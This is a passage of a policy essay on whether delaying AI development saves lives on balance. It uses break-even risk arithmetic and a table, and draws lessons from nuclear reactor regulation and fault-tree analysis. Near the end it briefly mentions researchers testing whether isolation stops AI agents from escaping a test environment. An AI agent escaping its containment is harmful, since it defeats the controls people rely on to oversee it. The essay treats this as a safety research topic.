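Even if the accusation is accurate, whether to slow AI down also depends on the stakes. If a year's delay would cause a million deaths and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the delay would save lives on balance as long as it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.0125 percentage points (one million divided by eight billion).

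If the worst case is instead ten thousand deaths, no reduction in its probability would offset the million lives lost to a year's delay. Even preventing a catastrophe that was certain to happen would save only ten thousand. The table gives the reduction at which a year's delay would save as many lives as it loses, including for a delay that loses fewer than a million. All the numbers are illustrative.

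| Deaths in the catastrophe | If the delay costs 1 million lives | If the delay costs 10,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No reduction is enough | 100 percentage points |
| 1 million | 100 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| 100 million | 1 percentage point | 0.01 percentage points |
| 8 billion | 0.0125 percentage points | 0.000125 percentage points |

Neither tobacco nor nuclear power shows where AI belongs in this table. The worst reactor accident in the Atomic Energy Commission's withheld update, with 45,000 deaths, would be near the top, while many safety advocates place AI at the bottom. If they are right, delaying AI could be justified even though a similar delay was harmful for reactors, and even if campaigners used identical tactics in both cases. But the delay could be a disaster if they are wrong about how bad the worst case is.

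According to the National Academies' summary, the economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough to justify acting. But the National Academies also point out that this assumes precautions are affordable and don't create significant new risks.

The strongest practical objection to this arithmetic is that nobody can measure such small changes in risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, detecting a reduction of 0.0125 percentage points by counting outcomes would require about 90 million worlds that delayed AI and 90 million that did not. Campaigners could claim that almost any restriction reduced the risk by that much, and their opponents could claim that it increased the risk by the same amount.

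Reactor engineers faced a milder version of this problem. Wellock describes how the commission's staff informally aimed to keep the chance of a major accident to one in a million at most. They could not verify that they had met this goal without generations of operating experience, but they could test individual pumps and valves, and they broadly understood how a reactor might fail. AI researchers, by contrast, don't agree on what a catastrophe would look like or which failures would have to come first.

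The objection is a good reason not to base a policy on a precise threshold, but it doesn't justify assuming that the change in risk is zero. It counts equally against confident claims that a delay would do no good. Researchers can still study particular safeguards. Engineers in the 1960s didn't trust the overall accident probabilities they got from *fault trees*, diagrams of how small failures combine into large ones, but they used the diagrams to compare designs. The overall accident odds in the commission's 1975 study were poorly supported, but the study correctly identified weaknesses that later contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. AI researchers could similarly test whether better isolation stops agents from escaping a test environment, even if they can't say how much this reduces the chance of extinction. A delay is easier to defend if developers would use it for work like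 this than if it would merely postpone the same risk by a year.
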